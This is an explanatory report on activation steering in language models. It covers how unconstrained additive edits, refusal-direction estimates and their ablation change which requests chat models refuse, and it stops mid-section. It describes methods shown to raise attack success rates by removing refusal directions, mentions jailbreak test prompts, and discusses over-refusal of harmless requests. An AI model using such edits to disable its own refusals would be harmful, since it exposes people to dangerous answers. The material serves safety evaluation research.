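# Unconstrained activation editing and its effect on refusal in language models

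## What activation editing is and what makes it unconstrained

Activation editing, or activation steering, is a family of techniques for changing how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters set by training. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less flattering or different in emotional tone, and to study what a model represents internally. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare an edit. Whoever runs the model can switch the edit off at any time. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that an edit aimed at a quite different trait can also change which requests a chat model refuses.

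### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in the terms that work on steering now uses. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part that works on each token separately. Each part computes an update from the token's vector and adds it back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into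 a score for every possible next token.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers communicate only through it, so a change at one layer changes the input of every later layer. Elhage and colleagues write that information added to the stream persists unless another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this. Their detailed analysis covered toy models of at most two layers, but large models also have the additive stream because it is part of the architecture.

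### Behaviours as directions

A vector is also an arrow in space. A behaviour corresponds to a direction if moving an activation along that arrow strengthens the behaviour and moving it backwards weakens it. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle). The weak version has plenty of support for features including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but a result for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models.

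How well a linear direction captures a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. In a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but "my" stones from "yours" with 99 percent. Lee and colleagues also point out that the best-known mathematical arguments for linear directions apply only to a model's last layer, whereas steering usually works best in earlier layers. Whether editing along a direction works therefore has to be tested for each model, layer and trait.

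Take v = (3, 4) and r = (0, 1). Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries, 3×0 + 4×1 = 4. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so v has length 5 and r has length 1. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, which gives 4 / (5×1) = 0.8. It compares only direction, with 1 meaning the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering towards several values at once, uses cosine similarity to detect redundancy, since two vectors with a similarity near 1 point in almost the same direction and no reweighting of them yields a new one.

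The projection of v onto r is the part of v that lies along r:

proj(v) = ((v·r) / (r·r)) r = (0, 4)

Subtracting it leaves (3, 0), which is perpendicular to r. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, split activations in this way and interpret the multiplier, here 4, as the degree to which the activation expresses the behaviour that r represents. They caution that the 4 is meaningful only relative to a reference point, such as the average activation on examples that lack the behaviour, because typical activations are far from the origin and most behaviours are usually present to some degree.

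A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen ones. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane. The projection of (3, 4, 2) onto that plane is (3, 4, 0), leaving (0, 0, 2). A single direction spans a one-dimensional subspace. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) builds its edits from k directions and treats the ordinary steering vector as the case k = 1.

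### The additive edit

The basic edit is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

The edit is h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is the activation the model continues with. With h = (1, 2), v = (3, 4) and α = 0.5, the result is h′ = (2.5, 4). A negative α pushes against the trait. Whoever runs the edit must also choose which layer and which tokens to apply it to.

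The best layer to edit differs between models, and researchers find it by testing. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, testing one layer at a time. The edit worked even at the first layer, was strongest at layer 6 and weakened at later layers. With the edit at layer 6, more than 90 percent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it. In Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

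Papers vary more in which token positions they edit. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, add it at every position. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, pick a single layer and a single position because they expect this to disturb the rest of the model least. The same α may therefore produce very different total changes to the activations in two papers.

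The value of α alone doesn't measure the strength of an edit, because doubling v and halving α gives the same edit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the size of the added vector relative to the typical size of the residual stream at that layer. Activations also differ in size between models. Li and Kasneci trained their method at α = ±0.5 on two models but at ±0.25 on Qwen2.5-14B, whose activations are larger at the layer they edited. Too large an α also damages the text. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of multipliers because GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at high values.

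The additive edit adds the same vector for every input, whatever the activation already contains. Marshall and colleagues contrast it with directional ablation, which subtracts the activation's own projection onto a direction and so removes more when that projection is larger. Both are forms of activation editing. The additive form is much more common for strengthening a trait, since ablation can only remove what is already there.

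### Where the steering vector comes from

The usual recipe for v is a difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues start from two-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, record the activation at that letter, subtract, and average over all n questions:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(question, answer with trait) − h(question, answer without trait)]

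Suppose the activations with the trait are (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and those without it are (1, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (3, 4). Because the two runs differ only in one letter, the subtraction removes most of the question's content. Turner and colleagues had used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (roughly, a model's willingness to accept changes from its developers), Llama 2 13B gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without an edit, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1.

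The examples need not come in pairs. Many researchers average the activations over a set of texts with the trait and subtract the average over a set without it, a method that *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as widely used. However, every other systematic difference between the two sets also ends up in v. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured this effect by deliberately drawing about 90 percent of the training examples from one cluster of topics. A mean-difference vector built from these examples had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46 percent. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that even where a trait is a direction, the direction recovered from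 limited data may include whatever else occurred alongside the trait. The method includes no check for whether these other differences are related to refusal.

The steering vector v can also be the weight vector of a linear probe, which is a classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. Direct optimisation instead adjusts v step by step until the model gives high probability to the wanted answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and the direction of a suitable feature can serve as v.

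### Unconstrained and constrained edits

Goyal and Daumé judge an edit on efficacy, whether it changes the target property, and specificity, whether it changes only that property. An edit is unconstrained when its maker chooses v and α for efficacy alone, with no example in the data, term in the objective or rule about the direction of v to protect refusal. Because "unconstrained" describes how someone chose the edit, not its effects, an unconstrained edit may still leave refusal intact by chance.

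Most researchers limit the edit's strength, α, to keep the text readable, as Panickssery and colleagues did. The edit still counts as unconstrained because this limit does not protect refusal. Goyal and Daumé's work is harder to classify. In the runs they call unconstrained, which aim to reduce refusals of harmless requests, they left harmful requests out of the examples used to compute the vector v. But their rule for choosing α maximises compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, and this favours edits that preserve refusal of harmful requests. The strength in those runs is therefore partly constrained, although the vector is not.

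In their constrained runs, they add harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples that v should imitate. Other methods use geometric constraints instead of data, and "subspace-constrained" has two nearly opposite meanings among them.

In one, the edit must stay out of a subspace. Li and Kasneci learn a unit vector r̂ that captures the harmful part of a steering vector and subtract the projection onto it:

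v* = v − r̂(r̂·v)

If v = (3, 4) and r̂ = (0, 1), subtracting the component of v along r̂ leaves (3, 0). Adding any multiple of this vector does not move the activation along r̂, at least at the edited layer. The obvious candidate for r̂ is the refusal direction, an estimate of the direction along which refusal varies, but here r̂ is learned instead. *SARSteer* (2025) makes the same subtraction for the opposite purpose. It starts with a vector that strengthens refusal in models that take audio input, then removes the part that lies in the subspace harmless requests occupy, so that the model does not start refusing those too.

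The other meaning is that the edit must lie within a subspace. Xenos and colleagues look for a subspace in which the target trait varies a lot and competing traits vary little, project the mean difference onto it, and discard the rest. *SafeSteer* (2025), a defence for models that take images, projects its raw vector onto a "safety subspace" but then recombines the parts inside and outside it with different weights, so the edit favours the subspace but isn't confined to it.

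In the floor example, the vector (3, 4, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2) if it is kept out of the floor and (3, 4, 0) if it is confined to the floor. Calling an edit subspace-constrained therefore explains little unless the reader knows which subspace is meant and whether the edit is confined to it or kept out of it. Xenos and colleagues chose their subspace to sharpen the trait, without regard to refusal, so their edit is unconstrained as this report uses the term.

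The plain unconstrained edit is the natural baseline because it is the simplest method that works. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) calls difference-of-means steering the standard additive-vector baseline, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) notes that comparative studies stress the importance of simple baselines. On AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended concepts, the method of Xenos and colleagues did beat the plain mean difference by 75 to 151 percent. But every constraint removes something from the edit. In the example above, removing the part along r̂ shortened v from length 5 to length 3, and some of what was removed may have carried the trait. Researchers therefore need to compare a constrained edit with the same vector without the constraint, to measure how much refusal the constraint preserves and how much it reduces efficacy.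 Without that comparison, a low rate of unsafe answers could mean that the constraint worked, that the vector never threatened refusal, or that the edit barely did anything.

An edit can weaken refusal, so that the model answers more harmful requests, or strengthen it, so that the model refuses more harmless ones. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, through fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this training tends to make them refuse some harmless requests too. Goyal and Daumé give the example of a model that will not explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Before any edit, their copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded safely to 97 percent of plainly harmful requests, but it also refused 57 percent of the harmless requests in the hard part of OR-Bench, a test set built to provoke such mistakes. *Analysing the Safety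 Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering models towards some traits with no explicit tie to refusal raised the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, while steering towards others lowered it. A lower share is not necessarily an improvement, since the model may be refusing more requests of every kind.

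## Locating the representations that refusal depends on

Protecting refusal during an edit, or checking whether an edit has disturbed it, requires an estimate of where refusal is represented in the activations. The usual estimate is a single direction. Work since 2024 has confirmed that such a direction strongly affects refusal, but has also shown that refusal depends on more than that direction.

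### Estimating a refusal direction

Most later papers follow the procedure that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At every layer they took the difference of means, as one would for a steering vector:

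r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

They took the activations at the tokens just after the instruction. A chat model's software wraps the user's text in a template, and the last few template tokens come between the request and the reply. At those tokens, the model has processed the whole request and is about to produce its first word. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) add in *COSMIC* that these positions carry less of the request's specific content than the words of the request do.

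Every combination of layer and token gives a different r, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind to find the one that affected refusal most and had little effect on anything else. In all 13 open chat models they tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, changing the activations along the chosen direction changed whether the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The claim that a single direction mediates refusal comes from this result.

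But the two prompt sets also differ in topic and wording, and r can include these differences, as any mean-difference vector can. Comparing candidates on held-out prompts eliminates those that have no effect, but it doesn't remove these differences from the chosen vector. Removing the direction lowered the score of the largest model in each family by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. Either r contains something besides refusal, or refusal itself helps with some of the TruthfulQA questions.

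Another weakness is how researchers identify refusals when comparing candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Siu and colleagues point out that a search for typical opening words can count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss "Here's why I cannot help". Their method, COSMIC, uses the model's activations instead of its output text. It scores a direction by whether adding it to the activations on harmless prompts makes them resemble those on harmful prompts, and whether removing it from those on harmful prompts does the reverse. On eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the directions COSMIC chose generally performed about as well as those chosen from text.

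The COSMIC paper also tests the method on models whose system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) told them to refuse everything. When only the prompts used for choosing a candidate carried this instruction, COSMIC mostly chose as well as before. When the prompts used for computing the means carried it too, the resulting direction was often worse. In Qwen2.5-72B, the attack success rate with the direction removed was 89 percent in the first case and 17 percent in the second, though in Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 63 to 84 percent. Still, it is safer to compute the means in a setting where the model answers the harmless prompts.

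### A direction and a reference point

Because the amount of refusal in an activation has meaning only relative to a reference point, Marshall and colleagues describe refusal as an affine function, which is a linear function with a starting point that need not be zero. If h₀ is the mean activation on harmless prompts, the position of an activation h on the refusal scale is

a = r·(h − h₀) / (r·r)

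An average harmless prompt scores 0 and an average harmful one scores 1. Suppose the harmless mean is (2, 3) and the harmful mean is (2, 9), so r = (0, 6). A harmful request with activation (1, 8) scores 6×5/36 = 0.83. If a steering edit changes this activation to (4, 5), the score falls to 6×2/36 = 0.33, much nearer to the harmless average, although the request is the same. If the score were measured from the origin instead, the edited activation would score 0.83, which is less high than it looks because the harmless average would score 0.5.

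Marshall and colleagues tested the affine account on ten open models. The most striking result came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The model produced strings of digits and word fragments when they set the component along r to zero, but its text stayed coherent when they set the component to its average on harmless prompts. Zero is evidently far from the component's normal values in this model.

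If the scale were perfect, a given value of a would produce the same chance of refusal for every prompt. In Llama 3 8B, refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts still differed at both 0 and 1, and the gap nearly closed only at values somewhat outside that range. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the estimated direction may be flawed, or that removing the projection may not erase everything. Siu and colleagues found that the better account depends on the model. On harmful requests, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B responded strongly to edits that measure from the origin, while two Gemma models responded better to affine edits.

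They also found that adding more of the direction does not always increase refusal. In five models with weakened safety behaviour, adding the direction at strength 1 lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points, with little increase in false refusals. Higher strengths gave erratic results, and at strengths 2 and 3 the weakened Gemma 2 9B answered more harmful requests than it did without the addition. A high score on the scale is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse, especially if the edit has pushed the activation far outside the range of ordinary prompts.

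### How many directions there are

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions instead of computing them by averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until it could both induce and suppress refusal while leaving answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. These directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40 percent less than the mean difference did. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 51.4 with the new direction and to 47.8 with the mean difference. This suggests that the mean difference includes components that aren't needed to control refusal.

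They then searched for cones, which are regions where every direction should affect refusal. They defined a cone as the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular vectors, with no negative weights, so a two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions sampled from a cone had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models. The largest Qwen model they compared had 14 billion parameters, so the number of dimensions in much larger models is unknown.

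Several directions in a five-dimensional cone could still act on a single mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. At any one layer, removing one of two perpendicular directions doesn't change the activation's component along the other. But when Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction throughout the model, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore used a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

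Their search found several directions that nearly met this criterion, relative to both the mean difference and each other. Each new direction affected refusal less than the one before, but all had more effect than random vectors, and in Gemma 2 2B their effects accumulated. The directions may be less diverse than those a freer search would find, because the researchers optimised them all towards the same example replies, which they had generated with the mean-difference direction.

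In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using a different method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) and compared its activations before and after. At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and split the change into perpendicular components, ranked by size. With ordinary supervised training, one component accounted for nearly all the change in each of the first ten layers, and the number of components needed to account for the change peaked around layer 20.

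The largest component predicted refusal accurately in later layers. Smaller ones corresponded to features such as hypothetical stories and role-play, and they fed into the largest one. In one hand-written jailbreak prompt, the component associated with fictional framing counted against refusal while several others counted towards it. An edit could thus leave the main direction alone at the layer being edited and still change what feeds into it in later layers. Pan and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe for refusal. It was almost perpendicular to each of the 100 largest components, which they take as a sign that it blends several features. Their method detects only what the extra training changed, so it may miss an ability that the model already had, such as recognising toxic content.

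*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* tests how many directions are enough to control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Miehling and co-workers used three standard methods to build subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They counted an edit as successful only if the reply changed as intended and remained coherent. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models, and more dimensions added little. That dimension was not unique, since all three methods gave effective directions in Qwen and two of the three did in Llama.

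This result is compatible with the five-dimensional cones, because if several directions can each tip the model into or out of refusing, any one of them is enough to control refusal. An edit along a single direction can therefore do serious damage. But keeping the activation fixed along that direction is not necessarily enough to preserve refusal, since an edit may act along one of the others.

### Refusals for different reasons

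Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. The same experiments on steering dimensionality included models instructed to refuse every request, even harmless ones. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. In Llama, removing the subspace had little effect. In Qwen, removing it changed refusal, but with three or five dimensions the text began to lose coherence, perhaps because more general abilities also depended on the subspace. A subspace built from harmful and harmless prompts hardly affected the instructed refusals.

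Part of this difference in dimensionality may come from the method. The researchers compared two kinds of prompt for safety refusals, but for instructed refusals they compared refusing and helpful replies to the same prompt.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four matched questions. In each set, one question asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of an invented person, and another asks for something it should not give, such as private details of a real one. The other two are near-copies of these that the model should answer normally. The matching removes much of the difference in topic and wording that affects ordinary estimates. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its original form and after further training in both kinds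 of refusal.

For each kind, Son and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on the answerable questions from the mean on the refused ones. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them. This adds no new evidence, because the projection follows from the similarity: two unit vectors with similarity 0.70 each project onto their midline with length √((1 + 0.70)/2) = 0.92.

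A probe trained to separate refused from answerable safety questions classified the knowledge questions with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A probe trained on the knowledge questions classified the safety questions with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The two kinds of refusal separated clearly only in the last layers, where the shared direction was associated with words such as "sorry" and the safety-specific part with words such as "legal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model computes whether to refuse before it computes the grounds. They kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, so their figures may not hold for borderline cases.

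Because of this overlap, an edit that weakens the shared direction may also make the model less likely to answer "I don't know". A test containing only harmful requests wouldn't detect that change.

### Where the model builds the direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, traced the refusal direction to the components that write it into the residual stream in four open models, from Gemma 2 2B to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. They edited the outputs of individual attention and per-token components in the layers before a given layer, instead of the whole stream at that layer, and checked how few components they needed to edit. Editing between 28 and 48 percent of them reproduced 88 to 101 percent of the whole-stream edit's effect on refusal.

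Editing only the remaining components had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi-4 Mini, but produced 18 percent of the full effect in Mistral and 35 percent in Qwen3-4B, so those two models store refusal more redundantly. The signal was also concentrated within the activation vector. Using about half of the vector's entries preserved 86 to 99 percent of the full effect. After a random rotation of the direction, the same restriction preserved almost none of it, which suggests that particular entries matter.

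These results show that a refusal direction estimated at a middle layer is the sum of contributions from many earlier layers. An edit applied before those contributions are complete can change them, even if it is perpendicular to the refusal direction at the layer where it is applied. The results concern a single mean-difference direction, and Siu and colleagues say they do not describe everything refusal depends on. The set of components also may not be the smallest possible.

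### Recognising harm and acting on it

A mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts mixes at least the model's recognition that a request is harmful and whatever makes it refuse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to separate the two in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran each model normally and again with the attention heads (parallel units within an attention part) most important for refusal switched off. Any difference between harmful and harmless prompts that remains with those heads off should be recognition. To isolate refusal, they contrasted the change the heads cause on harmful prompts with the change on harmless ones, which cancels effects of the heads unrelated to harm.

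In early layers the two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity around −0.9. In deep layers they were about as similar as two random vectors. Wu and colleagues infer that a model can detect harm without refusing. In support, they report that refusals stayed at 0 percent when they switched off the refusal heads and strengthened the recognition direction up to twentyfold.

That zero is less informative than it looks, because they had already disabled the heads that refusal depends on. Their tests on intact models are more useful. In one test they strengthened recognition on 100 ambiguous but harmless prompts, and in another they added the refusal direction to 100 Alpaca prompts. The models had not refused any of these prompts before.

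| Model | Ambiguous prompts read as harmful after strengthening recognition | Share of those refused | Alpaca prompts refused after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% |

Only Llama fits well with the idea that recognition and refusal are separate systems. Strengthening recognition usually made it give a darker answer with a warning instead of refusing, whereas the refusal direction made it refuse almost everything. In Mistral and Qwen, stronger recognition nearly always led to refusal, even though the two directions were close to perpendicular in deep layers. As Wollschläger and colleagues caution, perpendicular directions can still influence each other through later layers.

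Llama's result shows why a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts need not be one that later layers use to determine whether the model refuses. An activation encodes many features of a request, such as its subject, its tone and the source it resembles. A probe can use any feature that correlates with harm in the training prompts to tell the two sets apart, even if the model does not use that feature. High probe accuracy therefore shows only that the information is present. To test whether it affects refusal, researchers have to change the activation along the direction and compare the effect on refusals with that of a random direction of the same length.

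Even this test is incomplete, because a direction that affects refusal when someone alters it artificially may play no part in how the model handles ordinary prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues used an attack that optimises text added to a prompt, and found that such text could weaken one of their independent directions, so inputs can affect that direction. However, they optimised the text for exactly that effect, so the experiment doesn't establish that normal requests do the same.

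### Choosing an estimate

Suppose refusal depends on the first two entries of a three-entry activation, but the estimated direction, r̂ = (1, 0, 0), includes only the first. An edit that adds (0, 2, 5) has no component along r̂, so it passes a check against r̂ even though it changes the second entry by 2. A check against a subspace that spans all three entries would detect this change, but it would also count the change of 5 in the third entry, which has nothing to do with refusal. A rule against changes in that subspace would forbid the whole edit.

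A user who relies on one direction risks missing some of the representations that refusal depends on, and the independent directions and smaller components found in 2025 make this a real possibility. A larger subspace may also include representations that other abilities need. Qwen's loss of coherence in the steering-dimensionality experiments suggests how soon this can happen as dimensions are added. How many dimensions to remove from an edit is a separate question, because the answer also depends on how much of the wanted behaviour lies in them.

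Matched prompts like those of Son and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty, because they keep topic and wording out of the estimate better than two unrelated collections do. Computing r by more than one method, or at neighbouring layers, shows how far it depends on arbitrary choices. A claim that an edit "avoids the refusal direction" means little without the layer, token position and prompts behind the estimate, and evidence that changing the activation along that direction changes refusal in the model concerned. Wollschläger and colleagues cannot rule out further regions that nobody has found, so a geometric check cannot replace counting the model's refusals with the edit switched on.

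## Setting up the unconstrained baseline and measuring refusal under it

Four choices define an unconstrained edit: the layer, the token positions, the source of the vector and its strength. All four affect how much damage to refusal an experiment finds, so readers need to know them before comparing results.

### Layer, token positions and vector

Li and colleagues tried every layer of six chat models, with multipliers of −1, 0 and +1, to find where an edit changes its target trait most. They chose layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, layer 14 of 28 in Gemma 7B, and layers between five-eighths and three-quarters of the way through four Qwen2.5 models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test for Gemma 3 4B. A layer qualified only if a blinded judge model did better than chance at identifying the replies edited there as the ones showing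 the trait. They chose layer 16 of 34, near the middle of the qualifying range.

Li and colleagues ran their search on harmless prompts, so it could not measure a loss of refusal on harmful ones. They also report that the most prominent refusal direction was in the range of layers where steering worked best. A search for the strongest effect on a trait may therefore select the layers where refusal is easiest to disrupt.

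Ong and colleagues edit every token of both prompt and reply, whereas Goyal and Daumé edit a single position, which they choose by searching the last five. Li and colleagues describe their edit inconsistently, first as added to the prompt tokens and elsewhere as added to all positions after the prompt. Editing the prompt tokens changes the activations from which the model computes its opening words, while editing later positions alters the computation of every word it writes afterwards. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code to see which edit was used.

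The vector should come from data that doesn't overlap with the refusal tests. Li and colleagues took traits such as sycophancy and openness from public datasets, and kept their test prompts out of the data they used to estimate the refusal direction. That precaution is necessary because 45 of the 100 harmful test requests in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) come from older collections that researchers also use to estimate refusal directions.

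To be useful as a baseline, a vector must also move its own trait in the intended direction. Ong and colleagues accepted only vectors that did so significantly. Of 67 traits, 52 passed in each of two Gemma models and 47 passed in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Strength

Suitable edit strengths can differ widely between models. Goyal and Daumé's best α for a mean-difference vector was 1.0 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0 in Gemma 2 2B, although their stated search range ended at 4.0. Ong and colleagues scaled every vector to unit length and corrected for the layer. Even so, the largest usable coefficients were at most 0.06 in Gemma 3 4B and at least 0.3 in Qwen2.5 7B.

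Researchers usually raise α until the trait stops getting stronger or the text gets worse. Suppose an edit gives these results, which are invented for illustration:

| α | Replies that show the trait | Harmful requests that get unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 81% | 24% |

Someone who looks only at the trait score will choose α = 3, which scores three points higher than α = 2 but adds 15 unsafe answers per hundred harmful requests. Tuning on harmless prompts won't reveal this increase, because a model that no longer refuses anything answers them just as well. Checking text quality won't reveal it either, since harmful answers can be fluent.

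Adding refusal to the tuning rule avoids the problem but partly constrains the edit. This happened in Goyal and Daumé's runs, where the rule guided the choice of both position and strength. For a true baseline, the researcher should tune on the trait alone and then measure refusal at every strength, as Li and colleagues did from −1.5 to 1.5. The resulting curve also lets the researcher compare the baseline with a constrained edit at equal efficacy. If they are compared at equal α instead, the constrained edit may look safer merely because it is weaker.

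### Control runs

Every comparison needs a baseline run of the same model with α = 0 and the same prompts, system prompt, sampling settings and judge. The system prompt alone can change refusal a great deal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that Llama 2 70B fully refused 38 percent of their harmless prompts with its original system prompt and 14 percent without one. Baselines also differ between models. When Goyal and Daumé tested unedited models on harmful requests with jailbreak prompts added, Llama 3.1 8B responded safely 55 percent of the time and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B did so 92 percent of the time.

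It is also worth confirming that the edit was active. Li and colleagues tested general knowledge with two benchmarks, MMLU and TriviaQA. For each of the four Qwen models, the TriviaQA score is the same to one decimal place without an edit and under each of six edits, although MMLU scores change by up to 12.3 points. An active edit would probably change at least a few answers, so the identical scores are a reason to check whether the software applied the edits in the TriviaQA test.

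A second control replaces v with a random vector of equal length, to measure how much of the damage comes from the size of the disturbance alone. Each entry is drawn from a normal distribution, and the result is rescaled to the length of v and added at the same layer and positions. A random vector has almost no component along the refusal direction, because its cosine similarity with any fixed direction in d dimensions is typically around 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. Several draws are better than one, since a single draw may be unusual. In a small check with one sampling seed, Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale.

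The text must also remain coherent. An edit that is too strong produces repetition or word fragments. A search for refusal phrases scores this broken text as compliance because it contains none, while a harmful-content classifier scores it as safe. If the researcher counts every reply that fails to answer as a refusal, broken text raises the refusal rate.

Li and colleagues had their judge label incomprehensible replies separately and excluded them from the total when calculating the attack success rate. If 100 harmful requests produce 8 unsafe answers and 20 incomprehensible replies, the rate is 8/80, or 10 percent, rather than the 8 percent it would be if all replies counted. In nearly all their runs, fewer than 5 percent of replies were incomprehensible, so the exclusion made little difference. It could matter more with stronger edits, so a paper should report the number of incomprehensible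 replies alongside the rate.

Ong and colleagues instead first limited the editing strength to the range in which every sampled reply passed two checks. The first check allows perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, to rise by at most 20 percent when the unedited model scores the reply. The second requires a unique-content ratio of at least 0.3, which catches repetition that perplexity can miss because repeated text is easy to predict. Goyal and Daumé measured perplexity only on replies to neutral requests. On harmful requests, a model that always wrote "I cannot answer" would score as fluent.

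### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into general, control and robust. For each, they subtract the unedited model's score from the edited model's:

Δ = m(edited model) − m(unedited model)

Here m is a score for which higher is better, so a negative Δ means damage.

General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated skills. It is measured with perplexity, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), and GSM8K (math problems).

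Control specificity means that an edit preserves behaviour closely related to its target. (The term is unrelated to control runs.) If an edit is meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests, the related behaviour is refusal of plainly harmful ones. Refusal is less obviously related to tone or flattery, but anyone checking whether an edit to either is safe still has to test whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it has started refusing harmless ones.

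Robust specificity means preserving that related behaviour when the form of the input changes, especially when someone adds a jailbreak prompt. Goyal and Daumé combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests to get 2,500 test cases. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they surveyed, two tested control specificity, one only partly, and none tested robust specificity. In their experiments, edits that did well on the first two kinds of specificity still weakened refusal under jailbreaks.

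A fixed set of jailbreak prompts can establish only a minimum level of risk. Chao and colleagues note that attacks developed against an undefended model give a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, because an attacker who knows the system can adapt to it. The same is true of testing an edited model with prompts not designed for it.

### Refusal rates and test sets

Two rates describe refusal:

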